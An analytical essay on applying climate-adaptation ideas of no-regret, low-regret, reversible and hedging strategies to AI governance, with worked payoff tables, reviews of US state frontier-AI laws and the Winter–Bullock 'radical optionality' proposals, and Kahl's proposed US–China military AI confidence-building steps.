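# No-regret and low-regret strategies for governing AI under deep uncertainty

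## What makes an action "no-regret"

A no-regret action leaves whoever takes it at least as well off as not acting would, in every future they consider. A low-regret action leaves them only slightly worse off in the futures where it proves unnecessary and helps substantially in others. Both terms came into AI policy from planning for climate change, where engineers and governments have to build now for conditions decades ahead that nobody can forecast. Since 2025, writers on AI have applied them to steps governments could take before anyone knows how capable or dangerous AI systems will become.

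### Planning without a forecast

Dams, rail lines and houses outlast the climate their engineers designed them for. Stéphane Hallegatte, a French economist of climate adaptation, addressed this problem in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009). A new structure must cope with a wide range of conditions over its life, which makes it harder to design and more expensive to build. Engineers cannot rely on a single climate model to predict those conditions, and Hallegatte saw good reasons to think that better information would not arrive soon.

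The lecture slides *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change* put the lifetime of water infrastructure at up to 200 years and of energy infrastructure at up to 80, and use Paris to show why it is difficult to design for a future climate. One model projects that Paris in 2070 will have roughly the climate of Córdoba in southern Spain, while another projects a climate closer to that of Bordeaux. Designing a building for Córdoba is no harder or more expensive than designing one for Paris, but designing one that works in both climates is.

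Hallegatte advised looking for robust designs, which perform acceptably across many futures though perhaps best in none, instead of optimising for one projected climate. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a World Bank working paper by Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012), illustrates the difference with three plans for controlling floods and irrigating farms below a forest. The plan with one medium-size dam does best if rainfall and land management follow past patterns, but it does harm through erosion, silt and flooding if rain grows heavier and demand for timber rises. A plan with two smaller dams and a little forest management comes second in the expected future but does some good in all four futures in the paper. An official who doesn't trust the forecast therefore has a reason to choose the smaller dams, even though they would perform somewhat worse if it proved right.

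Deep uncertainty makes forecasts untrustworthy in this way. It exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how actions lead to outcomes. Hallegatte and colleagues also include disagreement about how much each outcome is worth. They contrast deep uncertainty with ordinary risk, such as the number of car accidents in France each year, which anyone can estimate from past records. For rainfall in Ghana at the end of this century, one climate model projects a 20 percent increase and another a 30 percent decrease. The share of models that project an increase is not the probability of one, because the models all rest on the same incomplete knowledge and may share an error.

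Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty. For example, a system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes would cost $20 billion to build. A first guess put its benefits at $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on how heavily the analyst discounts the future. Varying the other assumptions within reasonable bounds (the chance of such a storm, the full cost of a flood, and how much weight to give to losses that fall on the poor) produced benefits from $0.6 billion to $140 billion, so an analyst could defend either building the system or not building it.

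Disagreement about AI is at least as deep, and AI forecasters have no established physical laws to start from. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that the parties differ in their assumptions about baseline risk and may be unable to agree on the underlying probabilities. If so, they cannot agree on how much prevention is enough. Policy that depends on a forecast then tends to fail because the parties either deadlock over the assumptions or settle on a plan with too much confidence and the future turns out differently.

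### The definitions

No-regret strategies are the first of five kinds that Hallegatte recommends; the others are reversible choices, safety margins, soft measures and short time horizons. He counts a strategy as no-regret if it yields benefits even without climate change. The 2012 paper gives three examples. Fixing leaks in water pipes is almost always a good investment, whatever the climate does. Limits on building in certain flood-prone areas, such as parts of coastal Louisiana and Florida, reduce losses from storms that already strike there. In many coastal cities, a sea wall would pay for itself at today's sea level and become more valuable if the sea rose.

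That test considers only a future without climate change. In *Addressing Human Vulnerability to Climate Change*, Heltberg, Siegel and Jorgensen (2009) require net social benefits under all future scenarios. An action can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a large flood defence can attract people to the low ground behind it, a side effect that Hallegatte and his co-authors point out, and losses are then greater if the defence fails. The defence could therefore be worth building if the sea level stays the same but a mistake if it rises far enough.

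Let B(a, s) be the net benefit of action a in future s, and let n be not acting. In the strict sense, a is no-regret if B(a, s) − B(n, s) ≥ 0 for every future s under consideration. Some definitions add conditions. ClimateXChange's *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, a Scottish briefing, also requires that the action involve no hard trade-offs with other policy objectives. *Adaptation in the UK* (Ranger, Millner and colleagues, 2010) requires that it leave planners free to respond to later changes.

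Low-regret has no equally precise definition, because "little" and "substantially" are matters of judgement. CDKN (2017), a network that advises developing countries on climate, allows an additional cost if it is small compared with the losses avoided. UKCIP's *Identifying Adaptation Options* (2007), a British guide, describes low-regret options as having relatively low costs and benefits that may be relatively large, but mainly if the climate changes as projected. The line between the two categories is unclear even in the guide's own examples, which list avoiding construction in flood plains under no-regrets and restricting development in flood-prone areas under low-regrets. The difference may be who bears the cost (a firm choosing a site for itself, or landowners whom a planner forbids to build), but the guide does not explain it.

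### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering three AI measures. It could require companies to report incidents in which their systems cause harm or nearly do. It could set up a public agency to test new models for dangerous abilities. Or it could introduce strict licensing, which would bar companies from releasing a powerful model without a permit. The numbers below are invented, and each one is the net benefit compared with doing nothing.

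| Action | AI stalls | AI advances steadily | AI advances fast, with severe risks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Testing agency | −1 | 5 | 25 |
| Strict licensing | −20 | −2 | 60 |

Incident reporting is no-regret because it beats doing nothing in all three columns. The testing agency is low-regret because it wastes a little money if AI stalls and is worth 25 if the severe risks arrive. Licensing is neither, although it has by far the highest value in the last column.

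The comparisons so far measure each action against inaction. In decision theory, "regret" has another meaning, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in the early 1950s. It is the difference, in a given future, between the result of the best available action and the result of the action chosen. If AI stalls, the best available result is 1, from reporting, so a government that chose licensing has a regret of 1 − (−20) = 21. Doing the same subtraction for every cell gives a second table.

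| Action | Regret if AI stalls | Regret if AI advances steadily | Regret if AI advances fast | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 1 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Incident reporting | 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Testing agency | 2 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Strict licensing | 21 | 7 | 0 | 21 |

Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. If the government can take only one action, the rule favors licensing, the only one of the three measures that is neither no-regret nor low-regret. Incident reporting has a higher maximum regret than any option except doing nothing. In the dangerous future, a government that had passed only a reporting law would be 10 better off than if it had done nothing, but 50 worse off than if it had chosen the best action.

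Governments can usually adopt more than one measure, though. If the effects of the three measures simply add up, reporting improves any package by 1, 4 or 10, depending on the future, so it is always worth including. Under minimax regret, the best choice is now all three measures together, with a largest regret of 21, compared with 85 for reporting alone. Showing that a measure is no-regret therefore justifies including it, but not adopting it alone.

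A package of measures can be no-regret even if one of its parts is not. Reporting and the testing agency together yield 0, 9 and 35, so the pair passes the test even though the agency alone fails, because the gain of 1 from reporting offsets the agency's loss of 1. An advocate could use this to get a measure that fails on its own accepted as part of a no-regret package. Comparing the package with versions that each leave out one measure would reveal this. The totals also assume that the measures' effects add up, which may not be true. Licensing might not work without the agency's tests, or the two might compete for the same few engineers.

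### How extreme is it to minimise regret?

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which many people find hard to accept. An official might give the dangerous future a 1 percent chance and split the rest evenly between the other two. Licensing then has an expected benefit of about −10 and reporting one of about +2.6, yet she must still choose licensing under the rule. If she raises the probability of the dangerous future and keeps the other two equally likely, reporting has the highest expected benefit up to about 3 percent, the agency from there to about 27 percent, and licensing above that. She could exclude futures she considers too unlikely, but under deep uncertainty any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

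Under this rule, a government's choice between two options can also depend on a third that it rejects, which seems strange. If the table also included a research subsidy worth 40 if AI would otherwise stall, 0 if it advances steadily and −30 if it advances fast, the subsidy would have the largest regret, 90, and the government would reject it. But including the subsidy would raise the regret of licensing in the first column from 21 to 60, so the government would now choose the testing agency instead of licensing.

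Hallegatte and colleagues answer a related complaint, that robust methods in general are too pessimistic. They reply that the choice among strategies may be unavoidably sensitive to poorly understood worst cases, and that this sensitivity comes from the situation rather than the method. They would have the affected parties and outside experts work through the range of futures together and decide which risks to accept, so that the chosen strategy need not do well in every worst case. This is a fair defence of considering bad futures, but a weaker defence of minimax regret, which leaves no room for deciding that some risk is acceptable.

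The no-regret test avoids most of this trouble. If reporting is better than doing nothing in every future, it is better whatever probabilities people assign to those futures, so sceptics and alarmists can both support it. This is the test's main appeal under deep uncertainty. But the test establishes only that reporting is better than doing nothing, so choosing between reporting and licensing still depends on the probabilities.

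The no-regret test differs from the precautionary principle, although the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2022) describes no-regrets actions as a follow-up to that principle. The precautionary principle is usually taken to mean that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protection against it. Someone could use it to justify strict licensing and accept a loss of 20 if the harm never comes, whereas the no-regret test rules out licensing because of that loss. An action can also be no-regret when there is no threat of catastrophe, as with fixing a leaking pipe. In machine learning, "no-regret" has a separate meaning. It describes algorithms that make a long series of choices and whose average regret, compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, shrinks towards zero.

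### If it always pays, why has nobody done it?

When an action is said to be worthwhile in every future, economists will suspect that its costs or benefits have been miscounted, and sometimes they are right. Hallegatte lists better building norms among his no-regret strategies. Later in the same slides, on the trade-offs facing Paris, he notes that stricter norms mean higher construction costs, higher rents, smaller homes and more difficulty for modest households in finding one. Residents would bear those costs even if the expected heat never came. The norms may still be worth having, but whether they are no-regret depends on how much weight the higher rents are given.

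In other cases an action would bring real gains, but obstacles prevent people from taking it. Hallegatte found that adaptation in Mumbai could cut direct flood losses below their present level, and that the city had neglected many no-regret options. He suggested three possible reasons: failures in capital markets, a lack of political will or the small economic weight of the marginalised people who would benefit, and the division of responsibility among institutions. Ranger and colleagues similarly expect that in many cases in Britain, the hardest part of adaptation will be agreeing on objectives and overcoming political and institutional obstacles, more than the climate itself.

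Mengesha's explanation for AI fits the second pattern. Preparations for AI failures benefit many parties a little, while the burden falls on the few who must slow down, deploy less widely or pay for standby capacity. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors. So a reporting rule could be worth 4 to the public and still be a loss to every company that has to file the reports. Calling an action "no-regret" therefore always requires saying for whom. Ignasse (2023), in a Delft thesis on Dutch water policy, makes the related point that regret is inherently subjective, even though no-regret measures come up often in that field as a way to handle uncertainty.

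A measure can still be no-regret despite this objection, but whoever claims this should be able to name the obstacle that has kept the measure from happening, and should subtract the burden of removing it from the measure's payoff. If overcoming the companies' resistance lowers the government's payoff by 2, reporting falls to −1 in the future where AI stalls, and it is low-regret at best.

### What the easy step uses up

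A measure can pass the test by doing better than inaction and still be a poor use of money. Ranger and colleagues note in a footnote that their no-regrets options are not necessarily no-regret in terms of costs or trade-offs with other investments. *Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies* (Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis, 2011) gives a much stricter test. The economist's usual rule for scarce funds is to spend them where the last unit of money does the most good.

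In AI policy, political attention may be scarcer than money. Legislators who have passed one AI law may feel that they have dealt with AI. In the example, reporting is worth 10 in the dangerous future and licensing is worth 60. If passing the reporting law lowers the chance of licensing in that future by more than about 17 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds the gain, and reporting is no longer no-regret. The table doesn't show this because it treats the government's later choices as fixed.

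Supporters of small first steps reply that such steps make larger ones easier. UKCIP recommends no-regrets options for the near term partly because organisations are more likely to carry them out, and partly because later measures can build on the experience. Ranger and colleagues report that in the British water sector, measures such as reducing leaks and managing demand can "buy time" before companies commit to infrastructure they cannot undo. Incident reporting might work the same way. A legislature that wanted to license AI models would need to know what had gone wrong with earlier ones, and a few years of reports would provide that information. If this makes licensing more likely in the dangerous future, then reporting is worth more there than the 10 in the table.

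## Reversible, safety-margin, soft and short-horizon strategies, and their AI counterparts

Few actions turn out well in every future, so Hallegatte's four other strategies limit the harm from actions that may prove to be mistakes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay for the legal research organisation LawAI, makes the fullest case for governing AI this way. It advises governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. The essay does not mention Hallegatte, so matching his strategies with its measures is a matter of interpretation, although the reasoning is sometimes almost the same.

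### Choices that can be undone

A government can undo or change a reversible strategy at low cost when new information arrives. Hallegatte and colleagues give the example of a city deciding whether to allow building on land that might flood if climate change raises the river. Refusing has a known cost, because the city forgoes profitable development, but it can lift the ban almost immediately if the land proves safe. If the city allows building and the land proves dangerous, it has to protect the houses or move people out, and both are difficult and expensive.

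Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless ban does the city 3 units of harm and a mistaken permission does it 30. The ban has the smaller worst case, and the city can tell this without knowing how likely a flood is. But if the city were confident that the chance of a flood was below about 9 percent, it would do better on average by allowing building.

Legal definitions are a good AI counterpart. Many proposed AI laws apply only to the most advanced models, to spare small companies, so they have to define those models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but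 the law would probably still not have covered R1, and correcting the threshold would have required a new bill.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency write such definitions because agencies can revise regulations faster than legislatures can amend statutes, though companies would lose some predictability. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the dollar figure to assure startups that the law would not apply to them.

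The essay's case against a federal ban on state AI laws is even closer to the land-use example. A 2025 bill in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. If states remain free to legislate, Congress can still override them once it settles on a federal standard. But a ban would be hard to lift, since Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023).

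Keeping a choice open is valuable only if someone learns something in the meantime. Hallegatte and colleagues would put a monetary value on that flexibility only where decision-makers are confident that time will resolve some of the uncertainty. Doing little can also be hard to undo. In one scenario in Hallegatte's slides, Paris prepares for a mild climate until 2025 by providing air conditioning only for vulnerable residents. If the city then learns that it will have the climate of Córdoba, it ends up with air conditioning everywhere, high energy costs and expensive building refits.

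### Protection bought early

A safety margin is extra protection built in at the start because adding it later would cost far more. Water managers in Copenhagen design new drains for 70 percent more runoff than the city has now. According to Hallegatte and colleagues, nobody calibrated that figure precisely, but the managers think it is enough for almost any climate this century. Making a new pipe wider costs little, while replacing one under a street is expensive, so the managers can choose the wider pipe without knowing how likely heavier rain is.

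The strategy fails when the future requires a different solution rather than a bigger version of the same one. Copenhagen found this when planning for extreme rainfall. Climate-ADAPT's *The economics of managing heavy rains and stormwater in Copenhagen* reports the city's calculation that continuing to rely on traditional sewers would be a net loss for society. The city chose to expand the sewers and add around 300 projects that hold or drain water at the surface.

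The nearest AI equivalent of a safety margin is spare state capacity. Winter and Bullock want governments to employ more first-rate experts than today's rules require, and suggest a reserve corps from industry that governments could call on in an emergency. Recruiting experts takes years, so a government that starts during a crisis will be too late.

But experts are a more expensive safety margin than wider pipes. Companies can pay them many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but even Britain spends far too little, according to the essay. Experts' knowledge also goes out of date, so a government has to keep paying to maintain the margin.

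### Warnings, insurance and plans

A soft strategy uses institutions or money instead of a physical structure. Hallegatte contrasts early warning, evacuation and insurance with sea walls and dikes, and in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* he also counts long-term planning as soft. An insurer can change its premiums every year as it learns more about a risk, whereas raising a dike means rebuilding it. In their 2011 paper, Hallegatte and colleagues judge that a warning system would probably have saved many lives in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, but governments set one up only afterwards. Warnings get people out of a flooded district but don't keep the water out of their homes.

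Reporting rules and whistleblower protections serve a similar purpose for AI. They alert a government to problems without restricting what companies may build. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would require one email every few months from each of about five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea.

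Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, and the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The reasons were legal and political and had little to do with new evidence about AI. Making a measure easy to revise also makes it easier to drop without new evidence.

Whistleblower protections make it safer for employees to disclose what companies leave out of their reports. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that also protects disclosures about dangers when no law has been broken. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing such a model without warning could have done serious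 harm and would probably have been legal.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give a further reason to begin with such measures in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They criticise the demand that regulators wait for strong evidence of harm, a demand that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have used to delay regulation. They instead propose "evidence-seeking" policy, which aims first to help people identify, study and debate AI risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would serve it. Hallegatte and colleagues argue similarly about climate that simply waiting for more information is never an option, because someone has to produce it through experiments, monitoring and analysis. Neither argument settles how much a government should restrict AI while the evidence comes in.

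### Short commitments

Uncertainty about the climate grows with time, so a decision that lasts thirty years has to work in a narrower range of futures than one that lasts a hundred. Hallegatte and colleagues think it may be rational to build cheaper houses with shorter lives in areas that may become prone to flooding. Foresters have already done something similar by choosing species they can harvest sooner.

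However, someone has to pay for rebuilding, and the commitment to a site may outlast the houses. A district of thirty-year houses could still be a district two centuries later because, as the same paper notes, infrastructure and urban plans influence where people live and work even after the original structures are gone.

In law, the equivalent is a sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a set date unless someone renews it. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, recommends sunset clauses and compulsory periodic reviews for AI regulations. Winter and Bullock suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met.

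Sunset clauses and if-then rules both keep today's commitment small, but each has a weakness. A useful law can expire because the legislature is deadlocked, even if everything learned since its passage supports keeping it. An if-then rule requires someone to choose the right condition in advance, which is itself a forecast. SB 1047's $100 million threshold was a similar condition, and it would have been out of date within months.

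### Matching the strategy to the decision

*Rethinking adaptation for a 4°C world* (Stafford Smith, Horrocks and colleagues, *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, 2011) accepts Hallegatte's five strategies but argues that planners need a broader classification of decisions to see where each strategy fits. It classifies decisions by three criteria. The first is how long a decision lasts, including both the time to carry it out and how long its consequences last. The second is whether the direction of change is known. For example, sea level will rise and only the pace is uncertain, whereas rainfall in many regions could increase or decrease. The third is whether different futures call for more or less of the same response, such as a higher or lower sea wall, or for a different response, such as leaving the coast.

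A decision is no-regret if the same response is right in every future. The paper calls such decisions "rare but precious". Short-lived decisions can mostly follow changes as they happen. For long-lived decisions, the paper's advice depends on the other two questions.

| Direction of change | What different futures call for | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Known | More or less of one response | Safety margins, shorter commitments, deliberate delay |
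| Known | Different responses | Reversible and soft measures, with hedging |
| Unknown | More or less of one response | All four strategies |
| Unknown | Different responses | Hedging, and delay where possible |

Hedging here means preparing for several futures at once, for instance by planting different tree species in different parts of a forest, knowing that some will be the wrong choice. Stafford Smith and colleagues also warn that research may not narrow the range of possible futures. Better climate science has often widened it, as researchers discovered processes they had not appreciated, such as ice sheet dynamics. When research widens the range, there is less to gain from delaying a decision.

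AI policy probably belongs in the rows that call for different responses. People who agree that AI systems are becoming more capable still propose very different policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over the development of the most powerful systems. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid such centralisation by speeding up technologies that favour defence. Winter and Bullock argue that good information, skilled staff and flexible legal powers would help whichever of them is right. If so, this capacity has more uses than a wide drain, which only carries water.

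### The case for radical optionality

Winter and Bullock rest their argument on four assumptions:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real possibility of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
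- The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

The essay leaves others to defend the first assumption. If all four assumptions hold, a government that waits for transformative AI before preparing will have to regulate it in a hurry and with little information.

Their policy list includes reporting and transparency rules, with independent audits added later, as well as whistleblower protection, flexible definitions, hiring, and holding off on a broad ban on state laws. They also want agencies, companies and allied governments to share information about risks, and more testing of models by both governments and independent organisations. They say the government should write voluntary security standards to protect AI companies' models and secrets from theft, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

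They say these steps will help "regardless of when and how transformative AI is developed", which leaves out the future in which nobody develops it. They concede that most of the measures would be redundant if progress stalls, so the package is low-regret at best, rather than no-regret. Even that depends on how much governments put into it, and they want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital".

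They defend the spending by arguing that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted and a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would still repay its cost a thousand times over in expectation. A measure that costs C and has a chance p of producing a benefit V is worth buying when pV > C. For a 5 percent chance to give an expected thousandfold return, V has to be 20,000 times C, or $20 trillion for a measure costing $1 billion.

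This is an expected-value argument, and under deep uncertainty people cannot agree on p. Its supporters could reply that the benefit is so large that the measure breaks even at a probability of 0.005 percent, so people only need to agree that p is higher than that. They can do so even if some put p at 1 percent and others at 50 percent.

A bigger problem is that the calculation leaves out harm. A measure powerful enough to improve the outcome of transformative AI might also make it worse, for example by helping a future government abuse its control over the technology. If the measure has a probability q of causing harm H, it is worth funding only when pV > qH + C. When V and H are both enormous, the cost hardly matters, and the decision depends on p and q, which nobody knows. Winter and Bullock make a similar point against the precautionary principle, arguing that the potential benefits of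 AI may be as vast as its risks. They would fund only measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but this assumes we can tell which measures those are, which is the hardest part of the calculation.

Hallegatte and colleagues describe the same weakness in climate economics. If an analyst gives enough weight to extreme damage, cost-benefit analysis can justify ending all greenhouse gas emissions immediately. In their 2011 paper, they still prefer cost-benefit analysis with estimated probabilities where there is enough information, provided that analysts check whether the result holds under different estimates. A light reporting rule would probably pass that check because it costs little and gives the state little power to misuse, but an almost unlimited budget might not.

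### Too slow, too permanent or too general

People who expect AI to become dangerous soon will find this programme too slow. If capacity takes years to build and that happens in two, the government will have neither the staff nor the rules it needs. Winter and Bullock reply that governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, for example, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. They add that an international ban on developing the most advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even its supporters should back the modest measures in the meantime.

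That is a fair answer as long as the modest measures don't use up the political attention that stricter ones would need. But the essay also accepts that preparation may no longer be enough once serious danger appears, and it doesn't say how to tell when that point has come, so officials could still be arguing about it when they need to act.

Other critics worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures involve gathering information or hiring people, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They left wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of abuse. In their view, the US government's dispute with Anthropic shows this danger, because officials appear to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in contract talks.

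They are less convincing on whether anyone could remove the new apparatus later. They argue against strict rules because regulatory regimes are harder to remove than people expect. An agency with a budget, a staff and a reporting law behind it would also be hard to remove, and certainly harder than a building ban that a city can lift overnight.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, starts from similar uncertainty but reaches a different policy. Howell argues that risk management assumes people know what might go wrong. Generative AI adapts to endless uses within human institutions, and nobody fully understands either the technology or the institutions, so regulators cannot prevent harms they cannot foresee. Howell considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses, along with arrangements such as insurance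 for dealing with harm afterwards. Another text from AEI, the think tank that published the report, likens general AI rules to red flag laws, which required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle, and warns that such rules sacrifice a new technology's benefits.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to reporting and whistleblower rules, because they can reveal harms that no regulator had thought of. It applies with more force to laws that make companies set out in advance how they will manage catastrophic risks. Howell's alternative also has trouble with uncertainty, since insurers have to judge what might go wrong. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, although specialist firms and startups are starting to offer cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI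 Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurance as an accidental brake on the use of AI in America. Even where cover is available, no payout could make up for a large enough catastrophe.

### What states have enacted

Some of the softer measures are already law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

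Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

Winter and Bullock expect transparency laws to cost companies little, because the laws mostly require documents companies were already publishing voluntarily. They think audits would be somewhat more burdensome but still cheap if well designed. They give no figures for either, and the cost of the Illinois audits won't be clear until companies have paid for some. In April 2026 they called worries about a burdensome patchwork of state laws "almost purely hypothetical". Illinois passed its law three months later, and companies will soon have three sets of rules to follow.

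New York's revenue threshold has a problem similar to SB 1047's. It exempts small companies, presumably by design, but that includes any small company that trains a powerful model cheaply.

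## No-regret steps between rivals: Kahl's list for US and Chinese military AI

A government can largely carry out a domestic reporting law by itself, but the value of a step between rival states also depends on what the other state does, and each side may have reasons to break its word. Colin Kahl, who led policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, has still suggested eight measures on military AI that the United States and China could explore as possible "no-regrets" steps.

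Kahl wrote the list as a member of a Track II dialogue, in which experts from two countries meet without representing their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run the dialogue since October 2019.

### Ranking dangers without probabilities

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl replies to Melanie Sisson, who divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases. The crisis starts with a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI-enabled system dangerously. The system then acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. If the response also relies on AI-enabled systems, they can fail too, and the crisis can escalate.

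Sisson wants the two governments to agree on which of these causes to tackle first. The usual method is to multiply each event's probability by its seriousness, but she finds "no widely accepted analytical means" of estimating the probability of such a crisis. One alternative is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system could start a crisis, though this leaves out unforeseen ones. Another is to begin with the technologies closest to military use, which requires predicting how fast they will develop. Sisson sees no reason to trust any of the three methods more than the others.

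Because the uncertainty is deep, two governments could defend quite different priorities. They would not need to settle that disagreement to take a step that is worthwhile however the priorities are ranked.

Kahl adds that agreeing on priorities would not make limits on military AI enforceable. Past arms control efforts suggest that states struggle to cooperate when they cannot tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Military AI is hard to identify because software for offensive hacking can sit in civilian as well as military networks, and a drone that runs on AI looks much like one that doesn't. Inspections thorough enough to tell the difference could expose military secrets. Kahl therefore looks for measures that might reduce misreading and accidents without a verifiable agreement on what each side deploys.

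### The eight proposals

For each proposal, the table gives a plausible account of what either side would lose if the other broke its word. Kahl does not discuss this.

| Proposal | If the other side walks away | If the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A common taxonomy of failures and incidents | Each military can still use it to classify its own failures | It hides its incidents, at little cost to the honest side |
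| Shared definitions of dangerous actions, such as "accidental" and "intentional" disruption | Little of value remains | It calls an attack an accident |
| Exchange of testing principles and documentation, but not code | Better testing at home remains, but the rival keeps what it learned | It sends misleading documents |
| Notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems, and safety lessons afterwards | The rival has had some help in watching earlier exercises | It exercises in secret while watching the other side |
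| Standard communication procedures for unintended effects | The cost of setting them up is lost | It blames a malfunction to delay the response to an attack |
| Protection of official channels against AI-generated fakes | Each side can still train its officials to doubt unverified messages | It forges messages to anyone who has stopped checking |
| Human authorisation of any weapons use in routine encounters, such as air intercepts | One's own forces are still less likely to fire by accident | Its systems may fire faster |
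| No use of AI to interfere with nuclear command and communications | Each side can drop its restraint | It prepares an attack that the honest side has ruled out for itself |

A military can benefit from a failure taxonomy, better testing and human authorisation even if its rival does nothing. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, proposes logging every case where an AI system's decision differs greatly from what its operators expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Any military could keep such a log without telling anyone. Training officials to check who is calling also protects them against fake calls from criminals or third countries.

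The United States can also benefit from giving notice of its exercises, even if China never does the same. If China knows that an approaching American drone swarm is part of an exercise, it is less likely to mistake the swarm for an attack. But notice also gives China time to position its sensors, so the step is low-regret only if those sensors would not pick up much of value.

Shared definitions and communication procedures are worth little unless both sides use them. The nuclear pledge is harder to classify. A state that already wants to avoid interference, because it could panic a rival into launching, loses little by promising. But if a state sees interference as a useful wartime option, the pledge would require it to give up that option with no reliable way to check that its rival had done the same.

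### The rival's conduct as one of the futures

Suppose the United States is considering exchanging testing documents with China. With invented numbers, the exchange is worth 4 if China sends honest documents in return, −1 if China takes the American documents and sends none back, and −3 if China sends misleading documents and American planners rely on them.

The exchange is no-regret only if China is assumed to keep its word. Under that assumption, it yields a gain of 4 however fast AI progresses. If China might instead send misleading documents, the exchange fails the test, and its expected value is positive only when the chance of honesty is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. The decision then depends again on a probability that people in Washington cannot agree on, which the no-regret test was supposed to avoid.

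For each future, analysts also have to specify how the rival would respond to either choice. If China would share its documents only after the United States had done so, the exchange produces the gain. If China would publish them anyway, the United States gets the same documents without sending anything.

The two sides could limit their losses by exchanging documents in instalments. With ten equal parts, the United States would lose 0.1 instead of 1 if China left after the first. Instalments help less against misleading documents, which look like good faith until someone relies on them. The United States could rely only on what it can check, but then honest documents would also be worth less than 4.

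### Nominal control and mutual suspicion

Sun's reply to Sisson exposes a weakness in the proposal on human authorisation. Sun writes that in many systems officially under human control, the person gives only formal approval and has little real opportunity to intervene. A military could technically keep Kahl's pledge by having an officer approve every recommendation within a second, and its rival would find that very hard to detect. But that military would lose most of the safety benefit for its own forces unless it gave the officer enough time and information to refuse, which would make its weapons slower.

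Sun would require strict human control or supervision for nuclear command and target identification, while some reconnaissance and logistics systems could eventually run without it, provided people can trace afterwards what the systems did.

Xiao Qian (2025), deputy director of the Tsinghua center, raises a broader problem in her reply, also titled *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. She describes the competition over AI as a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. In a security dilemma, states unsure of each other's intentions arm to protect themselves, which makes other states feel less safe and arm in turn, leaving all of them less secure.

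The dilemma can affect even steps that a state takes alone. Better testing makes American drones less likely to fire by mistake, but it also makes them better weapons. If China responds by building more of its own, the United States could end up less secure. A measure can therefore fail the no-regret test because of how a rival reacts, even if it would be harmless whatever AI turns out to be capable of.

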